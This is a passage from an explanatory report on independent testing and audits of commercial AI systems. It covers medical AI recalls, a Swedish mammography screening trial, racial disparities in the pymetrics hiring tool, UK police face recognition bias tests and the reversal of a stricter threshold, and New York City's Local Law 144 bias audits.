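The last two rows suggest another explanation. Devices that include hardware have more parts that can fail, and a manufacturer may recall one for overheating even if its AI works perfectly. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference. Ren and colleagues adjusted for it and many other differences. In their analysis, missing information about a clinical study raised the estimated rate of recall by 39%, but the plausible range ran from 16% lower to more than three times as high. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a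 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, though these estimates are also very uncertain.

Recalls are a poor measure of accuracy because somebody has to notice the fault first. A program that misses a few extra tumours may never prompt a recall if no hospital compares its results with later diagnoses. A reported clinical study doesn't guarantee quality either. According to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), 13 of the 43 recalled devices in the same group of 903 had a reported clinical study, but only four of those studies gave details of their design.

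Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest investors may push these companies to launch too early. Alternatively, large companies may sell more devices to more hospitals, giving users more chances to discover a fault.

### A well-tested tool for breast cancer screening

Much stronger evidence comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, compared this with a system in which AI sends most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marks suspicious areas for them. The software was Transpara, a commercial product from ScreenPoint Medical, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

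According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI and 52,872 to ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. They then counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. A higher rate in the AI group would suggest that the AI was causing radiologists to miss dangerous tumours.

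The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, although chance could explain the difference. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly received a negative result. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The trial tested radiologists and software working together, which is how the programme would use them, but it took place in one country and did not measure deaths.

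Gommers and colleagues list the Swedish Cancer Society, the Confederation of Regional Cancer Centres and the Swedish government as funders. None of them sells the software. A public screening programme gains directly if radiologists save time, and other countries can use the results free. The developer also gains, because an independent trial is a better advertisement than its own tests. But the developer might not have paid for such a large trial itself, particularly since a negative result could have destroyed its sales.

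The final results appeared three years after the last women joined the trial. If every screening programme had waited for this evidence, many women would have gone without a better service. The researchers partly avoided this problem by testing the software inside a working programme, where half the women in the trial received it immediately.

### A hiring tool at 156 employers

Independent tests of commercial hiring tools are much rarer. The largest covers pymetrics, which asks job applicants to play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and planning. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model then recommends applicants whose results look more like those of the employees. Applicants it doesn't recommend are unlikely to reach a human recruiter.

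In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. They used the four-fifths rule and also required the difference to be statistically significant. Across all positions combined, the tool recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier published a similar result.

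The results changed when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, as US guidelines on employment discrimination intend. Of the 772 positions with enough data, 82 (10.6%) failed the test for Black applicants, and these received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions failed, and these received about 15% of all applications from Asian applicants. Few positions failed for women or men. If Black and Asian applicants to the failing positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have been recommended.

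Pooling jobs can hide the problem. Suppose a tool recommends 70% of White applicants and 50% of Black applicants for one job, and 50% of both groups for another. The tool fails on the first job, with a ratio of 0.71. If each group applies to the two jobs in equal numbers, the combined rates are 60% and 50%, and the tool passes with a ratio of 0.83.

Finding this fault required no new technology or data. The developer, pymetrics, held the records and had already done the pooled calculation, so repeating it for each position would have cost little. It also tried to remove bias from each model during training, and outside researchers it paid had confirmed that it did this for seven models. Despite this spending on assurance, its published analysis missed differences that appeared in individual jobs. The official guidance for New York City's bias audit law also appears to allow auditors to pool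 data from several employers.

An employer could have checked its own positions only if it knew applicants' race. About 60% of applicants in the data had no recorded race, and employers could decide whether to let pymetrics collect it. More than half of the positions had too few applicants recorded as Black to test, so the true number of failing positions is probably higher than 82.

The results do not settle whether pymetrics or its clients underinvested in assurance. A failed four-fifths test can justify an investigation, but it does not prove illegal discrimination. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell how well the rejected applicants would have done the jobs, or whether a fairer model would have chosen equally good employees. Stanford University (2026) notes that the researchers do not yet know why the tools are biased. Without a known cause, the cost of a correction is hard to estimate.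 But the test was so cheap that the developer had little reason not to run it and investigate the positions that failed.

The study also can't show that the tool was worse than the recruiters it replaced. In a separate experiment, Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US employers and found discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. That figure is not comparable with the 10.6% for pymetrics, because the fictitious applicants had equally attractive résumés, whereas the people who played the games may have differed in ways that mattered for the job.

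### Rejection by every employer at once

One developer's tool can affect an applicant at many companies. pymetrics stored each person's game results for 330 days and reused them, so one poor performance could count against an applicant with several employers. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If the rejections had been independent, at the average rate of 41.8%, only about 3% would have been rejected all four times.

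The most widely reported figure, from Bommasani and colleagues, is that the tool rejected 4% of applicants to ten positions every time, but this represents only about 21 of the 522 people in the data who applied to exactly ten. Some of them may also have been poorly qualified for every job they tried. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with the fictitious applications, where rejections were close to independent, but this cannot rule out differences in ability because Kline and colleagues had deliberately made their applicants equally attractive.

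Pymetrics ran 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants, of whom 939 had usable results. At least 52 models recommended each of these applicants, so the tool did not exclude anyone from every possible job, though an applicant would not know which employers to try. Under a more realistic pattern of applications, a person needed to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

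An employer cannot discover this problem by testing its own hiring, because it would need to know what happened to the same applicants at other companies. The developer has that information, but its customers have no obvious reason to pay for the analysis.

### Why outsiders can rarely test hiring products

Michigan's researchers could test the sepsis model because their own hospital used it and had the patients' records. Researchers who want to test a hiring tool usually work for neither the developer nor the employer, so they need to obtain the tool's scores, applicants' race and sex, and details of the jobs. The developer may regard the scores as a trade secret, and applicants' data is private. Researchers can send fictitious applications to employers, but they see only the employer's final response and can't tell whether software or a recruiter caused it.

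The pymetrics study depended on a voluntary agreement, which the company could end with 30 days' notice. The company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information before publication, but it could not veto their findings. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

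A developer that shares its data risks damaging publicity, which a rival can avoid by refusing. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their results may discourage other companies from cooperating. They want legislators to consider giving researchers a legal right of access, as the EU has done for very large online platforms. Such a right would also reduce the selection problem, because researchers could choose products at random instead of waiting for volunteers. It would need strong protection for applicants' data and would place some burden even on developers whose products work well.

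### Tests of general language models

General language models are much easier to test. A researcher can buy access, submit many pairs of résumés that differ only in the name, and compare the scores to see whether the name affects them. Hofmann and colleagues (2024, cited in Bommasani and colleagues) varied dialect instead and found that language models made racially biased decisions about the speakers. Developers have since replaced many of the models available then, so the result may not apply to current ones.

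These experiments identify causes well because they change only one thing. They are less informative about commercial hiring products, which may use the same language model but add instructions, scoring rules and filters that could remove a bias or make it worse. The effect also depends on how the employer uses the scores. A difference of one point in 100 would matter little to an employer that reads every application, but it could exclude many people if the employer interviews only the top 1%.

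An employer that has bought a résumé-ranking tool could run the same paired test on the complete product, using its own job advertisements and cut-off score. The employer would not need information about applicants' race or access to the developer's code. The test would miss bias from differences that the employer didn't think to vary, such as gaps in employment. It also would not work for pymetrics, because changing a name does not change how somebody plays a game. Even a small employer could probably afford to test ordinary résumé software this way, if its contract with the developer allows testing.

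## Independent tests of police systems

Outsiders can rarely test a hiring product, but a government that buys software for its police can pay a laboratory to test it. The UK has done this for several face recognition systems and published the results. One test found that software used by every UK police force had large differences in error rates between racial groups. Documents and official answers show how ministers and police chiefs responded to this finding.

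### The Police National Database face search

Police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a doorbell camera, with photographs of people they have detained. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the Police National Database holds about 19 million of these photographs, and forces run around 25,000 face searches a month. The software scores each photograph for similarity and lists the closest ones that meet a set threshold. A trained operator examines the list and passes any convincing match to an investigating officer, who should look for other evidence before acting.

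The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, added face search to the database in 2013 and upgraded it in 2021. The current algorithm is made by Cognitec, a private company. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the Home Office's own tests in 2022 found seven times as many correct matches as before. The tests also found more false matches for women than for men, and the results varied between racial groups.

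In winter 2023 the Home Office commissioned a fuller test from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute. The Home Office was working to increase the number of face searches significantly, and it wanted the test to help police understand and reduce bias and to inform its next purchases.

### What the laboratory measured

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test with 401 volunteers (actors, film extras and police cadets). The laboratory searched for their faces among about 180,000 custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police. In 3,513 searches, the database also contained a photograph of the volunteer. With no minimum similarity score, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510.

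If the person being searched for is not in the database, any candidate the software returns is wrong. The laboratory ran 3,914 such searches and calculated the false positive identification rate, the share that returned at least one candidate scoring above a set threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, the rate was 5.5% for Black subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 0.04% for white subjects.

| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong candidate, Black subjects | Wrong candidate, Asian subjects | Wrong candidate, white subjects |
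|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 23.7% | 18.6% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 51.0% | 43.7% | 11.6% |

The rate also varied within racial groups. At 0.8, it was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The standard error for white subjects is as large as the rate itself, which suggests that the rate comes from a single volunteer. The rate for Black subjects is about 140 times as high, but that ratio is very uncertain. It is still clear that the rates differ, since chance would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand tests.

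A false match puts at risk a stranger whose old custody photograph appears in the results, not the person in the police's picture. The two usually belong to the same demographic group. The laboratory estimated the demographic makeup of these strangers if police searches followed the pattern of arrests. At a threshold of 0.7, Asian men would make up 27% of the wrong top candidates, although they account for only about 7% of the arrests. Black women would make up 9%, compared with about 1% of the arrests. White men would make up 29%, compared with about 69% of the arrests.

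The true rates are hard to predict because real searches differ from the test. The real database is about 100 times larger, so a search has many more chances of finding a lookalike, and false matches at any given threshold are probably more common for every group. But if the database resembles arrest records, more than four-fifths of its photographs show white people, compared with a third in the test. White subjects would therefore gain the most extra lookalikes, and the gap between groups may well be narrower than the laboratory found. Street-camera images are also often poorer than the laboratory's, which can change the scores.

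The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces use, but the Home Office's summary reports that the software finds a true match in over 99% of searches at the operational setting. In the laboratory's results, the software achieves this only at thresholds of about 0.8 or below, where the false positive rates for Black and Asian subjects are at least 4%. The summary nevertheless describes the bias as confined to "a limited set of circumstances".

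### The stricter threshold and its reversal

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. According to documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches returning a possible match also fell, from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

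At 25,000 searches a month, that would reduce the number with a possible match from about 14,000 to 3,500. The two percentages include both correct and wrong matches, so they cannot show how many real suspects the police would have missed. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removed more than nine-tenths of the false positives and lowered the rate of correct matches by only 1.6 percentage points. The loss is probably greater in practice, because blurred images tend to lower even the right person's score. The police could have measured it by rerunning past searches in which other evidence had confirmed the suspect's identity and counting how many suspects the higher threshold missed.

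The trade-off also differs between groups. Suppose police run 10,000 searches for Black women, half of whom are in the database. By the laboratory's figures, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 would remove about 435 wrong results and lose about 70 correct ones. In 10,000 searches for white men, it would lose about 90 correct results and remove no wrong ones, because the software returned no wrong results for white men at either threshold. Most arrests are of white men, so a force that counts only its leads would see the change mainly as a loss.

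In remarks quoted by DESIblitz, the council's lead for the database defended the reversal as a decision to protect the public from people who could cause harm, and said they were confident that renewed training and guidance would protect people from the bias. The Home Office replied that it took the findings seriously, that it had bought a new algorithm without statistically significant bias, and that trained officers reviewed every result.

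These are reasonable points if the officers' checks work. A wrong candidate does no harm if the operator rejects it, and a missed match can leave a violent offender free. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database, although nobody knew how many people police had questioned after a false match. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members oversee the forces, attributed the lack of known harm more to luck than to design (APCC, 2025).

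### Whether officers catch the errors

The government asked the police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, to examine how forces use face searches and whether the bias had affected anyone. The inspectorate published its report in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators did not know a match was "intelligence rather than evidence", and some did too little checking before they acted. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Users also searched with blurred pictures and pictures of several people, which makes the results less reliable.

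The findings weaken the main defence of the lower threshold. They do not show how often the checks fail, and a few bad cases among hundreds of thousands of searches could occur in a mostly careful system. But police do not always record their searches, so an error may go unrecorded. Inspectors also found custody photographs that forces should have deleted, so some people who should not have been in the database were at risk of a false match.

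The laboratory deliberately left human review out of its test. A separate experiment could measure it by giving operators an unlabelled mixture of correct and incorrect candidates and counting the incorrect ones they accept. Of the 550 wrong candidates in the earlier example, about 5 or 6 would reach an investigator if operators rejected 99% of them, and 110 would if operators rejected 80%. The Home Office's argument depends on how close the actual rejection rate is to each of these figures.

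### Who knew about the bias, and when

The policing minister, Sarah Jones (2026), in *Police*, gave Parliament several of the dates below.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | The laboratory shares its first findings with the Home Office |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs learn of the bias and then order a stricter threshold |
| October 2024 | Home Office ministers learn of the bias |
| April 2025 | The laboratory delivers its final report |
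| Late November 2025 | The Information Commissioner's Office learns of the bias |
| 4 December 2025 | The Home Office publishes the results |

The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator that audited the hiring tools, complained publicly about the delay. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. About 20 months had passed since the first findings, and police forces ran roughly half a million searches in that time.

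The Home Office paid for a good test, so underspending on testing does not fully explain this case. But it started the test two years after the 2021 upgrade. The police applied a remedy that cost no money for a month, then withdrew it. A larger testing budget would not have changed the decision to withdraw it, but earlier publication might have, because the regulator, the press and the people in the database could have objected.

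### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office chose a new algorithm from another company, Idemia, through an open competition. It scored bidders partly on how their software performed in its own test environment, according to its *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test of the Idemia product. The laboratory then found settings at which the chosen version was highly accurate without significant differences between groups.

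Replacing the old software has been slow. In December 2025 the Home Office expected to begin operational tests early in 2026. In November 2026 its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced that forces could start using the new algorithm in 2027, about three years after the laboratory's first findings.

Updating the software might have been quicker. In Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec says that it released the tested version, 5.5, in 2020 and has since improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias in several upgrades. The current version is 5.9. The laboratory tested only the version that police were using, so its results cannot confirm Cognitec's claim. Still, the claim suggests that part of the problem was the buyer's failure to keep its software up to date. In Australia,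 the New South Wales police stopped using a Cognitec algorithm in 2025 that they had licensed in 2011 and never updated.

### Essex Police and live face recognition

Live face recognition compares people walking past a camera with a watchlist, usually of people police want to find, and alerts officers to possible matches. In March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales used it, according to POST, Parliament's research service on science and technology. Essex Police, which used software from Corsight AI, had deployed the cameras 77 times by the end of August 2025.

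Essex Police then paused its use of live facial recognition. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that the force had identified possible accuracy and bias risks before the regulator's audit. Before the pause, Essex had said it would set the threshold at 0.6 or above to treat groups fairly, but the campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this number came from a test of a different company's software, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Scores from different algorithms are not comparable, so the number offered no assurance about Corsight's product. It is unclear whether this criticism caused the pause.

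Three outside evaluations appeared in March 2026, and they answered different questions.

| Evaluator | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Information Commissioner's Office | Compliance with data protection law | A "reasonable" level of assurance |
| National Physical Laboratory | Corsight's algorithm, using a standard set of volunteers | Found 89% of people on the watchlist, with no significant difference by sex or ethnicity |
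| University of Cambridge | Essex's system, using paid actors | Found 50.7% of people on the watchlist, and was better at finding men and Black people |

The laboratory found 89% of the people it was looking for and the university found about half, although both used a threshold of 55 on Corsight's scale. The most likely explanation is that people in the street turn their heads, walk behind one another and pass through bad light. The two may also have tested different versions of the software, since the university did its research in the first half of 2025 and the laboratory published its test of a version called Apollo 4 in 2026. Either way, a force that had read only the laboratory's result would have expected to find far more wanted people than it did. The sepsis model used in hospitals also performed differently at each site.

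The two evaluations disagree less about bias than the table suggests. In the laboratory's test, the software found 94% of Black men on the watchlist and 86% of white men. This difference is in the same direction as the university's, but the laboratory could not rule out chance. The official summary, Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, reports no significant differences at thresholds of 55 and 63. It does not report this for 50, which the laboratory also examined, so a force should not assume that the result holds at lower thresholds.

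The bias in Essex also differs from the bias in the national database, where innocent Black and Asian people were more likely to appear as false matches. The Essex software was more likely to recognise Black people who were on the watchlist. That could still be unfair, because a white suspect would be more likely to walk past unnoticed, but it does not mean that police stopped more innocent Black people.

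Both evaluations found few false alerts. The laboratory estimated one for every 57,000 people not on the watchlist with a list of 1,800 photographs, and one for every 5,700 with a list of 18,000. Essex had reported one false alert in more than 383,000 match attempts. If each attempt was one passer-by, the laboratory's rates would produce about 7 false alerts with the shorter list and 67 with the longer one. Essex may have used shorter lists or a stricter setting, or it may have missed some errors.

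Such figures also depend on the denominator. Bot Mutiny reports that a trial in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces and led to 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts. That is about one error for every 153,000 faces, or one for every 14 arrests. The rate per face is more useful to someone deciding whether to walk past the camera, while the rate per arrest gives an officer a better idea of how far to trust an alert. A civil liberties group disputed how police had calculated their error rate.

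The regulator's audit could not have settled any of this because it examined the force's data protection, not how often the software was right. Even a force with excellent records could be using software that misses half the people on its list. The regulator's audits of five forces produced 107 recommendations, all of which the forces fully or partly accepted, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*. The regulator also told forces to test routinely for bias.

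### US government tests of face recognition software

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms that companies submit and publishes the results. It began measuring differences between demographic groups in 2019. Any police force or foreign government can read the results without paying for a test.

Cognitec's results show how useful independent tests can be. Its highest false match rate, for West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9% in a 2018 version to 0.5% in one it submitted in 2024. The company told Biometric Update that the software it sold in 2025 was better still. Anyone at the Home Office who followed the results could have seen that the company's newer algorithms made fewer errors, although these are not exactly the versions in the UK database.

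The differences remain in the best products. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face comparison software, cites an analysis of the top-performing system in March 2025. The system's false positives were least common among Eastern European men between 35 and 50, and 358 times more frequent among West African women over 65. This ratio is larger than the one in the UK test, but that doesn't mean the system is worse. If one group has one error in ten million comparisons, 358 times as many is still only about one in 28,000. A buyer needs the rate for each group, the threshold and the size of its own database to estimate how many people the system will wrongly flag.

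Algorithm tests of this kind have the same limit as the laboratory test of Corsight's software. NIST's tests show which algorithm makes fewer errors on a common set of images, but they don't cover how well a police department's own cameras work or whether its detectives check the matches.

### Why a public buyer may spend too little

The people who decide how police use face searches get most of the benefit from a possible match and suffer little of the harm from a false one. They may therefore give too little weight to harm to outsiders, even though a police force, unlike a company, does not try to make a profit, and UK public bodies have a legal duty to consider equality.

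Suppose, using invented figures, that each wrong candidate takes up £10 of an officer's time, and that one in 500 leads to a wrongful arrest that costs the person arrested £20,000. The average wrong candidate then costs £50, of which the force bears £10. A force that considered only its own budget would count a fifth of the harm. In the earlier worked example of a developer's spending, an organisation that bears a fifth of the harm spends less than half of what it should on assurance.

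Wrongly matched people are also rarely able to complain, because few know that software was involved. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist in London, found out because a live camera system flagged him in the street. He says police held him for 30 minutes while he proved his identity, and he has taken the Metropolitan Police to court.

Leads and arrests, by contrast, are easy to count and publicise. The Home Office credits a pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, with 173 arrests in about six months. In 2025 the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" face searches and to check the available images before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025). A chief officer who followed that advice and also accepted the stricter threshold would have run more searches but got far fewer possible matches from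 them.

Victims of crime also benefit when police identify an offender, though they don't pay for the software. Because of this positive externality, a force that counted only its own costs might search too little as well as test too little. That makes it harder to say that the lower threshold was wrong. But it doesn't justify choosing a threshold without measuring how many correct matches the higher one would lose, since both victims and suspects would benefit from knowing.

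False matches waste officers' time, so police forces also have their own reasons to want accurate software. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, made this point to Wilding and Boffey. But the documents about the stricter threshold show forces complaining about lost leads, when they could have welcomed spending less time on wrong ones.

### Publicly funded testing

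Public funding suits this kind of test because much of the cost is fixed. The Metropolitan Police collected the volunteers' images in 2022 to test NEC's software. The National Physical Laboratory has since used largely the same material to test the Cognitec, Idemia and Corsight algorithms. No single force would have good reason to recruit 401 volunteers and assemble 180,000 custody photographs for its own use, but 43 forces can share the results. Using the same people each time also makes products easier to compare.

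Tests that reuse one set of volunteers all share its gaps. This set contains only 24 people of mixed or other ethnicity, too few for separate results. Its images are mostly clear, unlike many from crime scenes. Suppliers could also tune their software to the images if they obtained them, so the laboratory needs to keep the images private and occasionally replace them.

A laboratory that is independent of the supplier may also still depend on the buyer. The Home Office bought the database software, commissioned the test, received the findings and decided when to publish them. The laboratory reported the bias plainly, and there is no sign that the Home Office influenced the measurements, but the delay came afterwards. A rule requiring the laboratory to send its results to the regulator and the Home Office at the same time, and to publish them within perhaps three months, would have cost almost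 nothing. But it could make officials more reluctant to commission tests unless the law also required the tests.

The UK government now plans such a requirement. In November 2026 the Home Office announced that police technologies would need rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, sex and race. A new watchdog would oversee police use and could, in extreme cases, seek a court order to stop a force from using a system. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomes the plan but asks who will judge whether a technology works, what powers the watchdog will have and whether it will have enough money and expertise. The bill had not reached Parliament when he wrote.

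### Purchasing rules that require testing

A government can also require testing before it buys a system. In the purchase of the Idemia algorithm, for example, a supplier that did badly in the ministry's tests was less likely to win the contract. Such tests address the problem Akerlof described, because the buyer can see quality before it pays. They also give suppliers a reason to improve their products at their own expense before bidding.

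The UK cases suggest that a contract should require results for the exact product and version on sale, which would have exposed the borrowed threshold in Essex. It should also provide for a trial on the buyer's own cameras, since results in the laboratory and on the street differed so much there. A contract could also set a deadline for the supplier to update the software or for the buyer to retest it. Biometric Update suggests that suppliers or regulators should insist on such deadlines.

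Under such rules, a small supplier may not be able to afford the tests, which could leave a few large companies to compete for every contract. The buyer can reduce this problem by paying for the tests, as the Home Office did. A competition followed by laboratory and operational tests can also take years, during which police keep using the old product. An emergency update to a system already in use may therefore need a faster process.

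Purchasing rules also can't control what a buyer does after the sale. The Home Office could require an algorithm that works fairly at one threshold, but police chiefs could later choose another. The ministry has said the police can consider changing the new algorithm's national settings as a matter of operational policy. Unless a contract or law requires another test whenever the threshold changes, the 2024 reversal could happen again.

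New York City has more basic gaps in its oversight of AI. In 2023 the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, published an audit of AI governance at a sample of city agencies, including the police department, and found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches". Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports on his follow-up, which found that by April 2026 the city had only partly carried out his recommendations. It had defined AI, set up a steering committee and begun assessing risks, but it had no complete list of the AI tools its agencies used, no consistent citywide standards and no formal way for the public to raise concerns.

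Agencies reported their own tools, and some risk assessments were voluntary, so much of the system relied on goodwill. An agency could avoid scrutiny of a tool by leaving it off the list, which would make a rule requiring tests hard to enforce. The city replied that its latest annual report had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. That could reflect better reporting, more use of AI or both.

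The audit examined the city's procedures and did not measure how accurate any police tool was, so it cannot show that New Yorkers suffered more errors as a result. The City Council has since required a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability to analyse agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and handle complaints from the public. The office was due by June 2026, and that summer city officials said it was going ahead and the budget provided for six posts.

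## New York City's bias audit law in practice

Since 5 July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers to have some of their hiring software audited for bias. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI products. The law provides the main evidence on what compulsory AI audits do in practice. Researchers have learned a good deal about how many employers publish audits and what the audits contain, but much less about whether applicants get fairer treatment.

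### What the law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from using a covered tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website, including the number of applicants and the selection rate for each group. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. These applicants can ask for a different kind of assessment, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

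Developers have no duties under the law. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces it, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that a developer may hire an auditor and share the results with its customers, but each employer remains responsible for ensuring that an audit took place. DCWP does not approve auditors. An auditor must not have helped to build or use the tool, and must not have a financial interest in the employer or the developer.

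The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different obligations. The law also does not cover software that searches a database for people to invite to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a job.

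A first violation carries a fine of up to $500, and later ones cost between $500 and $1,500 each. Each day an employer uses an unaudited tool is a separate violation, and so is each failure to give notice. The city's lawyers can also ask a court to order compliance. But the law does not require an employer to fix or stop using a tool that gets a bad audit result. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and the city's Commission on Human Rights, a different agency, enforces the local version.

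### What the impact ratio measures

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 40% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.8, the minimum under the four-fifths rule. Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Asian women.

The law sets no minimum ratio. The city's rules include an example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Its ratio for women is 0.82, but only 25% of Asian women get a high score, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. An employer that published this result would have met its audit duty. The groups can also be small, as in this example, which has only 16 Hispanic men and 12 Asian women.

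In the city's other example, a résumé tool has 2,571 applicants whose sex and race are known. Of the 14 groups defined by both sex and race, only Native American women have a ratio below 0.8. The tool selected 7 of the 17, for a ratio of 0.79, and selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. Because they make up less than 2% of the data, the auditor may leave out their ratio, as long as the summary gives the group's numbers and the reason. This stops one person's result from deciding whether a tool looks biased, but it also gives the smallest groups the least protection. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, a fifth of the ratios were missing for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

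For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 16 men and 4 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that neither this measure nor an earlier one based on average scores can reliably detect bias, because each misses differences elsewhere in the range of scores. They worked for Holistic AI, which sells these audits.

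The ratio also doesn't measure accuracy. A tool that selected applicants by tossing a coin would score close to 1.0 for every large group. A tool that rejected everyone over 50 could also score close to 1.0, because the audit doesn't have to cover age, disability or pregnancy.

Employers can also pool their data, even if they used the tool to fill different kinds of jobs. Pooling can hide differences within individual jobs, as it did in pymetrics' own analysis.

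### How many employers published audits

Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, as job seekers would. The employers were a random sample, mostly of companies that had hired Cornell University graduates, so the study covers professional jobs better than warehouse or retail jobs. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

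| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Posted a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The study can't show that 95% of employers broke the law. Some may not have used a covered tool, or may have decided that theirs was exempt because a recruiter's opinion counted for more than its output. Others may have sent notices by email, which the students could not see because they did not apply for jobs. Some might also have been waiting for an auditor, or have had an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the employer needed one.

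Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. All 23 might be right, but nobody outside the companies could check. If most employers exempt themselves, a low publication rate is as much a result of how the law defines its scope as of disobedience.

Even published audits were hard to find. The students typically clicked through 17 to 19 pages without finding one. In September 2023, Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* that lawyers and auditors had helped find five companies' results, although Wright's team had found audits from 14 employers a month earlier. An applicant with less time and no list of companies to check would probably do worse.

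### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, looked for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and position. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit. An employer that continues to use a covered tool needs a new audit every year, but the researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

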